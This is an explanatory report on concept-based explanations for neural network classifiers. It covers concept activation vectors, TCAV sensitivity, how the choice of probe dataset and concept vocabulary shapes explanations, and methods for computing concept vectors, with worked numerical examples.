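# Concept-based explanations: explaining a model's predictions with human-named concept vectors

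## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output using properties that people have names for, such as stripes, a beak or a certain kind of gland in a tissue sample. It lists the properties that the network detected in an input and how much each one mattered to the output. Most research is on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, but researchers have also applied the approach to video and language models.

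The usual tool is the concept activation vector, or concept vector, proposed by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It is a direction in the space of numbers that a network computes internally, pointing from examples without a property towards examples with it.

### From a photograph to the word "zebra"

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph and outputs "zebra". The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Each layer of the network then computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. A layer's list for a given input is called its activations, and each number in it is the output of one unit, or neuron. Kim and colleagues found that they could identify simple properties such as colour from the activations of every layer, while objects and other abstract properties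 became easier to identify in the later layers.

At the end, the network computes one score, called a logit, for each class. In many networks, the zebra logit is a weighted sum, w · a + b, where a is the list of activations in the second-to-last layer, w is a list of weights that the network learned for "zebra", and b is a constant. The softmax function then converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Explanations often use the logit because a drop in the horse logit can raise the probability of "zebra" even if the zebra logit stays the same.

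A list of activations is also a point in space, with one dimension for each number. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but this example uses two. Suppose a photograph of a horse produces the activations (4, −3), and a similar photograph of a zebra produces (7, 1). The step from the first point to the second is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when shortened to length 1. If the steps for other pairs of plain and striped animals point in roughly the same direction, then (0.6, 0.8) is a concept vector for stripes. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, give the standard example from language, where words are represented by lists of numbers and the step from "queen" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "man".

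Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The zebra photograph scores 0.71 against the stripes vector, and the horse photograph scores 0. Doubling the zebra's activations would not change its score, because cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors.

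The last piece is the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the result of a calculation changes when each number that enters it increases slightly on its own. If the zebra logit in the two-unit example is the first activation plus twice the second, its gradient is (1, 2). The slope along the stripes vector is then 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2, so each step of length 1 towards "striped" adds 2.2 to the zebra logit. The zebra is five such steps from the horse, which raises the logit from −2 to 9. This slope is called the conceptual sensitivity of "zebra" to stripes, and the best-known importance score, the TCAV score, measures how often it is positive across a class. In a real network, several more layers usually follow the chosen one, so the gradient differs from photograph to photograph.

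### What a saliency map leaves out

Gradients also produce the most familiar kind of explanation for images, the saliency map. A basic saliency map colours each pixel according to the slope of the logit with respect to that pixel, so the pixels with the most effect on the logit stand out.

The map for the zebra photograph might highlight the animal's flank. But the flank has stripes, short fur, strong black-and-white contrast and part of the outline of a horse-shaped body, and any of these might have raised the score. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe this as a mismatch in the level of abstraction, because weights on pixels mark the parts of one image that matter, while people tend to reason in groups of similar things. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a well-known attack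 on after-the-fact explanations of this kind, points out that the map for why an image might contain a Siberian husky can look essentially the same as the map for why it might contain a transverse flute.

Some saliency methods also have technical faults. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), cites work in which gradient-based maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. A better method might fix that, but it would still produce a coloured region without a name. Concept-based explanations address the missing name.

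A concept-based explanation that says only that stripes mattered does not show where in the picture they were, while a map can show the location without naming the concept. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) treats this split as an open problem, and its method draws a separate map for each named concept, such as "yellow beak".

### Present, decodable, used

"The network saw stripes" can mean at least three things. The photograph may contain stripes. The stripes may be decodable, meaning that someone could tell from the network's activations that the photograph has them. Or the network may use this information, so that its zebra score depends on it.

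The notation in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a concept's presence, decodability and use. The paper splits a model into a first part h, which turns an input x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an output. A concept is a function c that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A concept's presence in a photograph x is c(x), which doesn't depend on the network. The concept is decodable if some function of the activations h(x) comes close to c(x). Whether the model uses the concept depends on g.

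The two-unit example shows how a concept can be decodable from a model's activations without being used in its prediction. If the activations stay the same but the zebra logit becomes four times the first activation minus three times the second, the horse and zebra photographs both score 25. The stripes are exactly as easy to read from the activations as before, but they make no difference to the score.

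The same thing happens in trained networks. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted a synthetic microscope lens into 40% of the pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, in one network's training data, so that the lens became a shortcut to the diagnosis. They trained a second network on pictures without lenses. They then ran both networks on the same test images, some with the lens, and estimated how much of the variation in each layer's activations the lens accounted for. The early layers of both networks encoded the lens. It disappeared from the activations about four layers before the end in the network trained without lenses, but still accounted for a large share of the variation up to the logits in the other.

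Tests of decodability can miss this difference. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. Rane and colleagues took the network trained on images without the lens and varied the test images so that the lens and melanoma appeared together more and more often. The lens's importance, as measured by the probe, rose to as much as 12% of the total over all the concepts and classes tested, although the network had not changed. With their own method, which accounts for correlations between concepts and classes, it stayed below 1%.

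Probes can also miss information that affects a model's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, on the task of counting objects. In the middle layers, swapping in other activations at the objects' positions flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions with high accuracy, but swapping the activations no longer affected the prediction. The final-layer result has a parallel in neuroscience. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode the kind of object a person is viewing from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

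Showing that a concept mattered therefore requires evidence that the model used it. The most direct test is to change the information about the concept and check whether the output changes too. The best direction for making that change may not be the best one for detecting the concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) assigns each concept two directions, one for detecting where the concept appears in an image and another for how the prediction responds when its presence varies. If that is right, a vector that detects stripes very well could still be a poor guide to how stripes affect the zebra score.

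### One photograph or the whole class

An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering a whole class. A local explanation might say that stripes raised the zebra score of a particular photograph, while a global one might say that stripes generally raise the zebra score. The global explanation may not hold for every photograph, such as one of a zebra in thick fog.

Each saliency map explains a prediction for a single input, so drawing general conclusions from the maps is laborious. Kim and colleagues give the example of maps for two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. To judge how much ears matter to "cat" in general, someone would have to go through the maps one by one and form an impression. A concept vector makes this easier because the same vector applies to every input, so an analyst can compute its effect on each photograph and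 then count or average the results. Elisha and colleagues map concepts in single images, then average over a class to conclude, for example, that blue eyes matter for "Siberian husky". However, a concept that matters a little in every photograph can have the same average as one that matters a lot in a few.

### Concepts, cues and taxonomies

Researchers use "concept" loosely. Poeta and colleagues quote a definition that includes any abstraction, such as a colour, an object or an idea. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) prefer to define a concept as a notion that someone can describe in natural language. In this report, a concept is a property, part or pattern that people have a name for and can recognise in examples.

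A cue is a perceptible property from which a person or a model can infer something else. The idea comes from the psychology of perception. Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, describe three stages of perception: people select part of what reaches their senses, organise it into cues such as ears, eyes and a nose, and interpret the cues as, say, a cat. In speech, loudness, pitch and speaking rate are cues to emotion. A cue can also be a concept. Stripes are a cue to "zebra", and they are a concept because people have a word for them.

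A concept vector can give wrong results when the cue appears without the concept. Cai and colleagues built SMILY, an image search tool for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. One of its sliders moves the search along a concept vector to find more or fewer "fused glands", glands that have run together, because the extent of fusion helps to separate two grades of prostate cancer. At its maximum setting, the slider brought up some images of benign stroma, the supporting tissue around the glands. These images had the cue, small dots that look like heavily fused glands, but no fused glands. Such results were rare, but pathologists found them jarring because the two kinds of tissue conflict biologically. A concept vector captures whatever distinguishes the labelled examples in the network's activations, which may not match the definition of a fused gland.

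The concept taxonomy defines which concepts an explanation may use, how detailed they are and how they relate. If its only concept for patterns is "patterned", no explanation of "zebra" can distinguish stripes from dots. The relations between concepts also affect what is easy to infer. In an example from Lee and colleagues, grouping dogs and cats under "pets" makes it easier to infer that they often appear alongside people than grouping them zoologically does.

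### Concepts named in advance and patterns named afterwards

The direct forerunner of concept vectors was *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which gave names to single neurons. The researchers assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit in a network, they found the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the labelled regions. A unit counted as a detector for a concept such as "lamp" if the overlap exceeded 4% of the total area the two sets of regions covered together. This threshold is lenient, but the ranking of networks stayed stable when the researchers changed it.

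They also found that individual units line up with concepts more often than arbitrary directions do. When they randomly rotated one layer's activation space, which preserves all the information in it, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. But many concepts are spread over several units, so Lee and colleagues consider the one-neuron view too simple. A concept vector covers both cases, since a single unit is the direction along one axis. Kim and colleagues also let users define a concept with their own examples, which need not come from the network's training data.

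Both methods start from names, so they can only find what someone thought to look for. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden scores badly, even if people would easily recognise that thing. The alternative is to let an algorithm find patterns first. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) presents ACE, which cuts the images of a class into segments, groups the segments that a trained network represents similarly, and discards those that fit no group. In pictures of police vans, for example, asphalt appears in almost every image and forms a group, though few people would have listed it as a concept for "police van". Grass that appears in only one picture is discarded.

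Discovery still requires human judgement. As Lee and colleagues note, someone has to label the groups by hand, and one person might call a group "asphalt" while another calls it "road" or "grey surface". Some groups may have no good name. Elisha and colleagues take a middle course. Their software proposes phrases such as "floppy ears" for a class and keeps those that a second model can locate in enough of the class's images.

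With concepts named in advance, the work runs as follows:

1. Choose the concepts, and collect examples with and without each one.
2. Compute a vector for each concept from the activations of a chosen layer.
3. Check which cues each vector responds to.
4. Measure how much each concept matters to a prediction or a class.
5. Test whether those measurements reflect what the model uses.
6. Present the result, as a list of words or an interactive visual tool.

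## Choosing the concepts, and how the choice shapes the explanation

An explanation of a zebra photograph can include stripes only if the list of concepts includes them. The list often comes from a probe dataset, a collection of inputs labelled with concepts and used to explain a model trained on other data. The choice of probe dataset determines which concepts can appear in the explanation and which images represent each concept.

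### Collections that people have already labelled

Broden, the collection that Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection, covers 1,197 concepts. It merges five existing datasets, which required many small decisions about words. The researchers joined synonyms under one label and ignored words for position, so "left front cat leg" counts as both "cat" and "leg". They excluded 29 overly general words, such as "machine" for a car, and any concept with fewer than ten sample images. Software then gave each pixel one of eleven colour names. A black pixel on a cat's leg therefore has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

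Broden has 584 object categories but only 47 textures and 32 materials, and this affected the names that neurons received. Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a name fitted the image patches that most activated a neuron. In the fifth layer, the workers accepted 71% of the Broden names and 91% of the names people had written. In the first layer, where colours and textures dominate, they accepted only 37% of the Broden names but 82% of the human-written ones. For example, one neuron received the Broden name "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

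The other standard collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, which crowd workers labelled with 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Each label came from a single worker without expertise in birds, and some workers called a belly "red" where others called it "rufous", a reddish brown. Most researchers use a reduced set of 112 attributes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced models that first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the output. The paper reduced the noise in the labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", all of them got that label. The paper then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

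The vote introduced errors of its own. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species labels with the original label for each photograph and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The species labels can mark a leg colour as present when the legs aren't visible, and the vote erases differences between males and females. If a vector for "red belly" is computed from such labels, some of its positive examples show no red belly, and the vector can represent other features of the species instead.

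The attributes also seem to leave out much of what identifies a bird. Saralajew and colleagues gave several classifiers only the attribute labels for each photograph, and the best one identified the correct species 37.5% of the time. Widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70% when given the photographs themselves. Noise in the labels probably accounts for part of the gap, but an explanation limited to these attributes may still lack a concept for something the model relies on.

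### Experts, crowds and general vocabularies

In some fields, experts already have a list of concepts. Pathologists, for example, look for "fused glands", the concept behind the slider that Cai and colleagues built. Such a list helps because the people who will read the explanation already use its words.

But a model may not use the experts' concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) that concepts fixed in advance may not predict the output well, or may not be learnable from the available data. They also cite researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, who would not have included those concepts in a list written beforehand.

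The same data may also have several good lists of concepts. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a synthetic dataset that can be explained by more than seven meaningfully different combinations of concepts. A naive search found one of them, while the paper's method found six. The paper suggests letting an expert choose among several sets, which makes the choice visible but still leaves it to one person's judgement.

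Crowd workers are a cheaper source of everyday words. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) used them to extract concepts for interpreting image classifiers. Other researchers take words from general resources such as ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that links everyday terms. *Concept Layers* (2025), which deals with language models, starts from an ontology, a hierarchy of concepts, and picks a subset to suit a body of texts. It aims to capture the main ideas in the texts, keep distinct ideas apart and preserve enough of the variation in the model's activations. *V2C-CBM* (2025) needs only common words. It combines adjectives with nouns, adds relations such as "made of", and removes any phrase containing a class name, since "zebra pattern" would be a poor explanation of "zebra".

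### Vocabularies proposed by a language model

Since about 2023, many researchers have asked a language model for the list of concepts. A recent example is Language-Anchored Decomposition, a method for image classifiers that Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) developed in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*. For each class, they asked GPT-4o-mini for exactly 25 visual concepts of two or three words each, without the class name. For "cat", these might include "pointy ears" and "green eyes". A filter removed vague words such as "object" and phrases too similar to each other, and the researchers asked for replacements until they had 25. The filter compared phrases using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, so that cosine similarity measures how well a phrase fits a picture or another phrase.

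The next step ties these phrases to the classifier's activations. The software locates "pointy ears" by drawing a small red circle at one place in the photograph and measuring how well CLIP matches the marked picture to "a photo of pointy ears". It repeats this over a grid, typically seven by seven. The results form a matrix S, with one row for each location and one column for each phrase. A second matrix, A, holds the classifier's activations at the same locations. The method then finds a nonnegative matrix W that makes S·Wᵀ as close as possible to A. Each column of W is a direction in activation space for one phrase. Phrases that contribute little to reconstructing the activations get small weights.

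Akash and colleagues conclude that the classifier, rather than CLIP or the language model, determines which names remain, but it can only select from the 25 candidates. Suppose a classifier recognises melanoma by the synthetic microscope lens from Rane and colleagues' experiment, but the language model did not suggest a lens. The activations for the lens would then be assigned to another phrase or to none. Rane and colleagues' method at least reports how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. The length of the list also mattered. When Akash and colleagues removed the top-ranked concepts, their score for the damage to the prediction was 0.860 with ten phrases per class, 0.902 with 25 and 0.956 with 100. They kept 25 in the main experiments to match competing methods, and they note that longer lists make each explanation harder to read.

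The proposed concepts can be poor. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that a generated vocabulary for birds included "a Mohs hardness of 10", a measure for minerals, and "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared generated lists with a general predefined one on four image models. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with the predefined list on all four, which the paper attributes to spurious correlations and invented associations in the generated lists.

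Repeating the same request to a language model also gives a different list of concepts. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through GPT-3.5 five times for a dataset with 100 classes. To compare two lists, they paired phrases with similar meanings and divided the number of pairs by the number of distinct concepts across both lists. The average was 0.48, where 1 would mean identical lists. If two lists are the same length, that score means about a third of the concepts in each have no match in the other. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so current models may be more consistent.

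Such differences can change a model's explanations even when they have little effect on its accuracy. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) asked GPT-5 for five concept sets for a video classifier and found that test accuracy changed only moderately. But accuracy is a weak test of the words. De Santis and colleagues cite a study in which random words gave similar accuracy to the original concepts, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes random phrases as a baseline. If one list contains "whiskers" and another does not, two equally accurate models can give different reasons for "cat", and we can't use their accuracy to choose between them.

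Some researchers therefore revise the list as they go. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that improves a library of visual concepts using its past performance and criticism from vision-language models. The method of De Santis and colleagues, like ACE, finds patterns in the trained model first and names them afterwards. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. GPT-4.1 then proposes a name for each pattern after comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that do not, and a model tests the name against further images.

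### Detail, overlap and opposites

Each list also has a structure, whether or not anyone designed it. Shi and colleagues used one prompt to request broader categories, and its worked example for "tench" lists "fish", "vertebrate" and "animal". These concepts are nested, because every fish is a vertebrate and every vertebrate is an animal. Examples can separate "fish" from "animal" only if they include animals that are not fish. If the examples came from a collection of aquarium photographs, the two words could end up with almost the same vector.

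Filters for near-duplicates remove some of the overlap, but their thresholds vary widely. Akash and colleagues reject a phrase whose cosine similarity to an accepted one reaches 0.80, Shi and colleagues reject it above 0.9, and De Santis and colleagues merge names only above 0.98. The three groups use different text models, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. All three filters compare phrases rather than pictures, so they can keep two concepts with different names that nearly always appear together. Importance scores may then split the credit between those concepts.

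A concept vector also depends on what counts as the opposite of the concept. "Not striped" could mean plain or spotted. In the two-unit example from the previous section, a plain horse produced the activations (4, −3), a zebra produced (7, 1), and the vector for stripes was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a similar animal with spots produces (10, −3). The step from the spotted animal to the zebra is (−3, 4), so the vector becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The network and the zebra photograph haven't changed, so the gradient of the zebra logit is still (1, 2). But the conceptual sensitivity to stripes falls from 2.2 to 1.0, because the vector now contrasts stripes with spots instead of with a plain coat.

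A missing label may mean only that nobody checked for the concept. Shi and colleagues had an object detector search each training image for the concepts listed for its class, and at first they counted the rest of the 4,751-concept vocabulary as absent. When people checked a sample of the unlisted concepts that the model had scored highly, they judged 72.9% of them to be present. Shi and colleagues now recommend leaving unchecked concepts out of the training signal, and De Santis and colleagues do this by giving them a third value, "not annotated".

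Rival concepts can also show that a label is less specific than its name. Shi and colleagues tested the detector on pairs of phrases that differ only in the action, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". It ranked the correct phrase higher in 54% of 236 pairs, barely better than guessing. A vector learned from the detector's labels for "jumping to catch a frisbee" might therefore represent little more than a dog and a frisbee. GPT-4o was right on 83% of the pairs, though it had also helped to write the phrases.

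### One classifier, two probe datasets

The best evidence that the choice changes the explanation comes from Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They took one network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and explained it with each of two probe datasets, using three kinds of explanation. The datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), were both parts of Broden.

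The simplest kind does not look inside the network at all. For each scene, it finds a weighted sum of concept labels that predicts the network's output, with a penalty that keeps the list short. These were some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
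| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper |

A likely reason the Pascal column links dogs to corn fields is that dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images, compared with 0.5% of ADE20k images. Someone who saw only that column might instead suspect that the network associates dogs with corn fields. The photographs also differ. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

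For the second kind, Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to name 123 neurons with each dataset, and they report that 60 of them received very different names. Neuron 239, for example, was a "pool table" detector according to ADE20k and a "horse" detector according to Pascal. The paper's appendix gives the number as 69, and the total depends on what counts as very different. The 69 include the pairs "car" and "bus" and "sea" and "boat", which are closer in meaning than "pool table" and "horse".

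These neurons may respond to both things. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only seven of the 69 passed the usual threshold for both names. However, ADE20k's label for a bus is "autobus", and all nine neurons in this group that were named "bus" using Pascal score exactly zero for "bus" on ADE20k. Those zeros may reflect the wording of the labels more than the behaviour of the network.

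For the third comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed a vector from each dataset for each of 32 concepts shared by the two datasets, then measured the cosine similarity between each concept's two vectors. The mean similarity was 0.087, according to a table in the paper and the 32 individual values in its appendix. The paper's text gives the average as 0.078, which is the median of those values. By either measure, a typical concept's two vectors are almost at right angles. The highest similarity was 0.267, for "ceiling", and three concepts had slightly negative values.

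Both sets of vectors nevertheless detected their concepts well. On average, the ADE20k vectors ranked an image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time, and the Pascal vectors did so 88% of the time, each on images from their own dataset. So good detection does not guarantee a stable direction. It is less clear how much of the disagreement comes from the datasets. Two vectors fitted on separate halves of ADE20k might also differ, because many directions in a large activation space can separate the same examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report that comparison, which would have shown how similar vectors from the same dataset tend to be.

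Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated how far each probe dataset departs from the network's training data. They retrained only the network's last layer on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained network matched the original on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. Because it could use everything in the activations, they treat these figures as upper limits for an explanation that can use only the labelled concepts. The ADE20k explanations therefore deserve somewhat more trust, although neither dataset comes close to covering what the network does.

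### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. That explanation is doubtful if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the activations of a standard image network. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above images without it, and normalised the scores to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the bird species.

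The pattern also held for the concepts in actual explanations. For each of ten scenes, the researchers looked at the five concepts ranked most important by a method that writes a prediction as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, with "toilet" at 39.9%, "shower" at 18.8%, and "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door" lower. Some concepts were easier than the scene they helped to explain. "Tennis court", for example, scored 74.0%, compared with 38.8% for the performance arena.

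Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that learnability is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Their results are evidence against the simple account in which the network first identifies a toilet and a bathtub and then infers a bathroom. But "necessary" seems too strong, because a network can combine many unreliable signals into a reliable one. If eleven independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 92% of the time. Real concepts are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a class could still be easier to recognise than any of the concepts that indicate it.

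The comparison also favours the classes. Every layer of the scene classifier was trained to recognise scenes, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on top of activations learned for another task, sometimes with as few as eleven positive examples. Using a network trained on scenes made no significant difference. In CUB, noisy labels probably lower the scores as well. A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust a concept's vector, which may represent something that tends to occur with the concept, but it is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

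### Matching data and the shortage of labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose images resemble the model's training data, and concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain. They also suggest using fewer than 32 concepts, because participants in their user study recognised a smaller share of them as the list grew. This limit is easy to follow, but the other two recommendations are much harder because few large datasets have concept labels, so researchers keep reusing Broden and CUB. Neither can provide a matching probe dataset for a chest X-ray classifier, for example.

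Labelling some of the model's own training images would solve the mismatch, but it is expensive, and Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that it may lead to overfitting. The newer alternative is to have a vision-language model label whatever images are available, which removes the shortage but lowers the quality of the labels. Debole and colleagues tested this with expert-written vocabularies, so only the labels came from the model. Depending on the task, those labels could still differ considerably from the experts' own, and the resulting models often predicted the right class from poor concepts. In the check by Shi and colleagues, people agreed with 90.7% of the concepts the detector marked as present. That is probably good enough for many uses, but the frisbee test suggests that agreement would be lower for concepts that involve actions or relations between objects.

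## Computing a concept vector from examples

Computing a concept vector is fairly simple once people or a model have labelled some examples. In the original procedure, from Kim and colleagues, an analyst collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of non-concept examples, usually random photographs. Some of their concept sets had only 30 images, found with a search engine. The analyst then picks a layer of the network, runs every image through it and records the activations. Many image networks arrange a layer's activations as a stack of grids, so the analyst flattens these into a single list. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) count 100,352 numbers in this list for a late layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and more than a million for a recent large model.

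The remaining step is to find the direction from the non-concept examples to the concept examples.

### Separating the points or subtracting their means

Kim and colleagues used a linear classifier, which finds weights w and a constant b such that w · a + b is positive for the activations a of concept examples and negative for the others. The boundary is the flat surface where this sum is zero. The weight vector w is at right angles to the surface and points towards the concept side, so dividing w by its length gives a concept vector of length 1. The usual choice is a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary to make the gap between the two sets as wide as possible. Real examples rarely separate perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical accuracy of 80% to 95% for these classifiers.

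The simpler method subtracts one mean from the other:

v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean activations of the concept and non-concept examples, and the bars stand for length. Suppose two concept examples have activations (3, 6) and (5, 6), so their mean is (4, 6). If the non-concept examples have mean (1, 2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the concept vector (0.6, 0.8). With the same concept examples but a non-concept set whose mean is (0, 3), the difference is (4, 3) and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), about 16 degrees away from the first.

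Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call their version of this method PatternCAV in *Navigating Neural Space*. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean of all the examples, instead of the non-concept mean, from the concept mean. If both sets are the same size, the joint mean in the first case above is (2.5, 4). The difference is then (1.5, 2), which again becomes (0.6, 0.8) at length 1. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the FastCAV vector before normalising is always a fraction of the difference of means, and half of it when the sets are the same size, so the two methods give the same direction.

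The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes another approach, which leaves out the non-concept examples and averages only the concept examples, so that the choice of random images has less influence. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses such averages alongside linear classifiers. In the example, the vector would be (0.55, 0.83). But this vector points from the zero point of the activation space to the concept examples, so it includes whatever they share with every other image.

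### Why a separator can point away from the concept

A classifier's vector can be very good at detecting a concept and still point in the wrong direction. Suppose stripes add 2 to the first activation and leave the second alone, while brighter light adds 4 to both. Four photographs of animals might then produce these activations:

| | Dark | Bright |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| Striped | (2, 0) | (6, 4) |

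The difference of means is (2, 0), so the concept vector is (1, 0), which is exactly the direction in which stripes move the activations. But the first activation alone is a poor detector of stripes, because the bright plain animal scores 4 on it and the dark striped one only 2. A classifier does better by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the effect of the light and gives 0 for both plain animals and 2 for both striped ones. A support vector machine therefore returns (0.71, −0.71), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0).

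This matters when the vector is used to measure importance. Suppose a class score equals the second activation. Its gradient is (0, 1), and adding stripes does not change the score. The conceptual sensitivity along the difference of means is correctly 0, but along the classifier's vector it is −0.71, which would suggest that stripes lower the score.

Pahde and colleagues call any variation unrelated to the concept, such as the light in this example, a distractor. They prove that distractors can tilt the vectors from logistic regression and support vector machines in this way. These classifiers predict the label from the activations, so they use anything that improves the prediction, whereas PatternCAV predicts the activations from the label. Its vector is the covariance between activations and label divided by the variance of the label, which for yes-or-no labels equals the difference of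 means.

The classifier's settings also affect how far the vector tilts. Ridge regression, another common choice, fits the labels with a penalty λ on large weights. In the four-photograph example, with labels of 1 and −1 and activations centred on their mean, its vector is proportional to (4 + λ, −4). Without a penalty, this is the support vector machine's direction. With λ = 4 it becomes (0.89, −0.45), and as λ grows it approaches (1, 0), the direction of the difference of means. Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression with a large enough penalty gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means in general, not only in this example.

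The scale of the activations has a similar effect. Making one activation 1,000 times larger makes its entry in the difference of means 1,000 times larger, but makes its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression 1,000 times smaller. Rescaling the activations first reduces the problem, though Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step.

They also tested the methods on images where they controlled the concept. They added timestamps to some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and used computer-generated birds whose parts they could swap. For each image, they defined the concept's true direction as the change in activations when they added or removed the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the support vector machine's vector was. The support vector machine was better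 at telling images with the concept from images without it.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the difference of means, because that method estimates something close to the average of those changes. In a second, more independent test, Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty for relying on the timestamp's vector, then used an attribution method to estimate how much of the prediction still came from the timestamp. In VGG16, the share fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 55% with the support vector machine. In two other networks, neither vector changed the share by more than three percentage points.

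Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means for measuring sensitivity, but think a classifier may be better for checking only whether the concept is present.

### Concepts that occur together

The difference of means cancelled the light because half of the photographs in each set were bright. It cannot cancel a property that is more common in one set than in the other. Suppose "red" shifts the activations by (1, 0) and "round" shifts them by (0, 1). If three quarters of the red images show something round, but only a quarter of the others do, the difference of means for "red" is (1, 0.5), which points partly in the direction of "round".

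Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, address this by estimating all the concepts at once. Like PatternCAV, their method predicts the activations from labels, but it uses the labels for every concept together:

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n

Y has one row for each of n images and one column for each concept, and Z holds the activations. The columns of Y and Z are centred, and I is the identity matrix. The small penalty α stabilises the estimates for rare or correlated concepts. Each row of B is the shift in activations associated with one concept when the other labels stay the same. In the example, the row for "red" would be very close to (1, 0).

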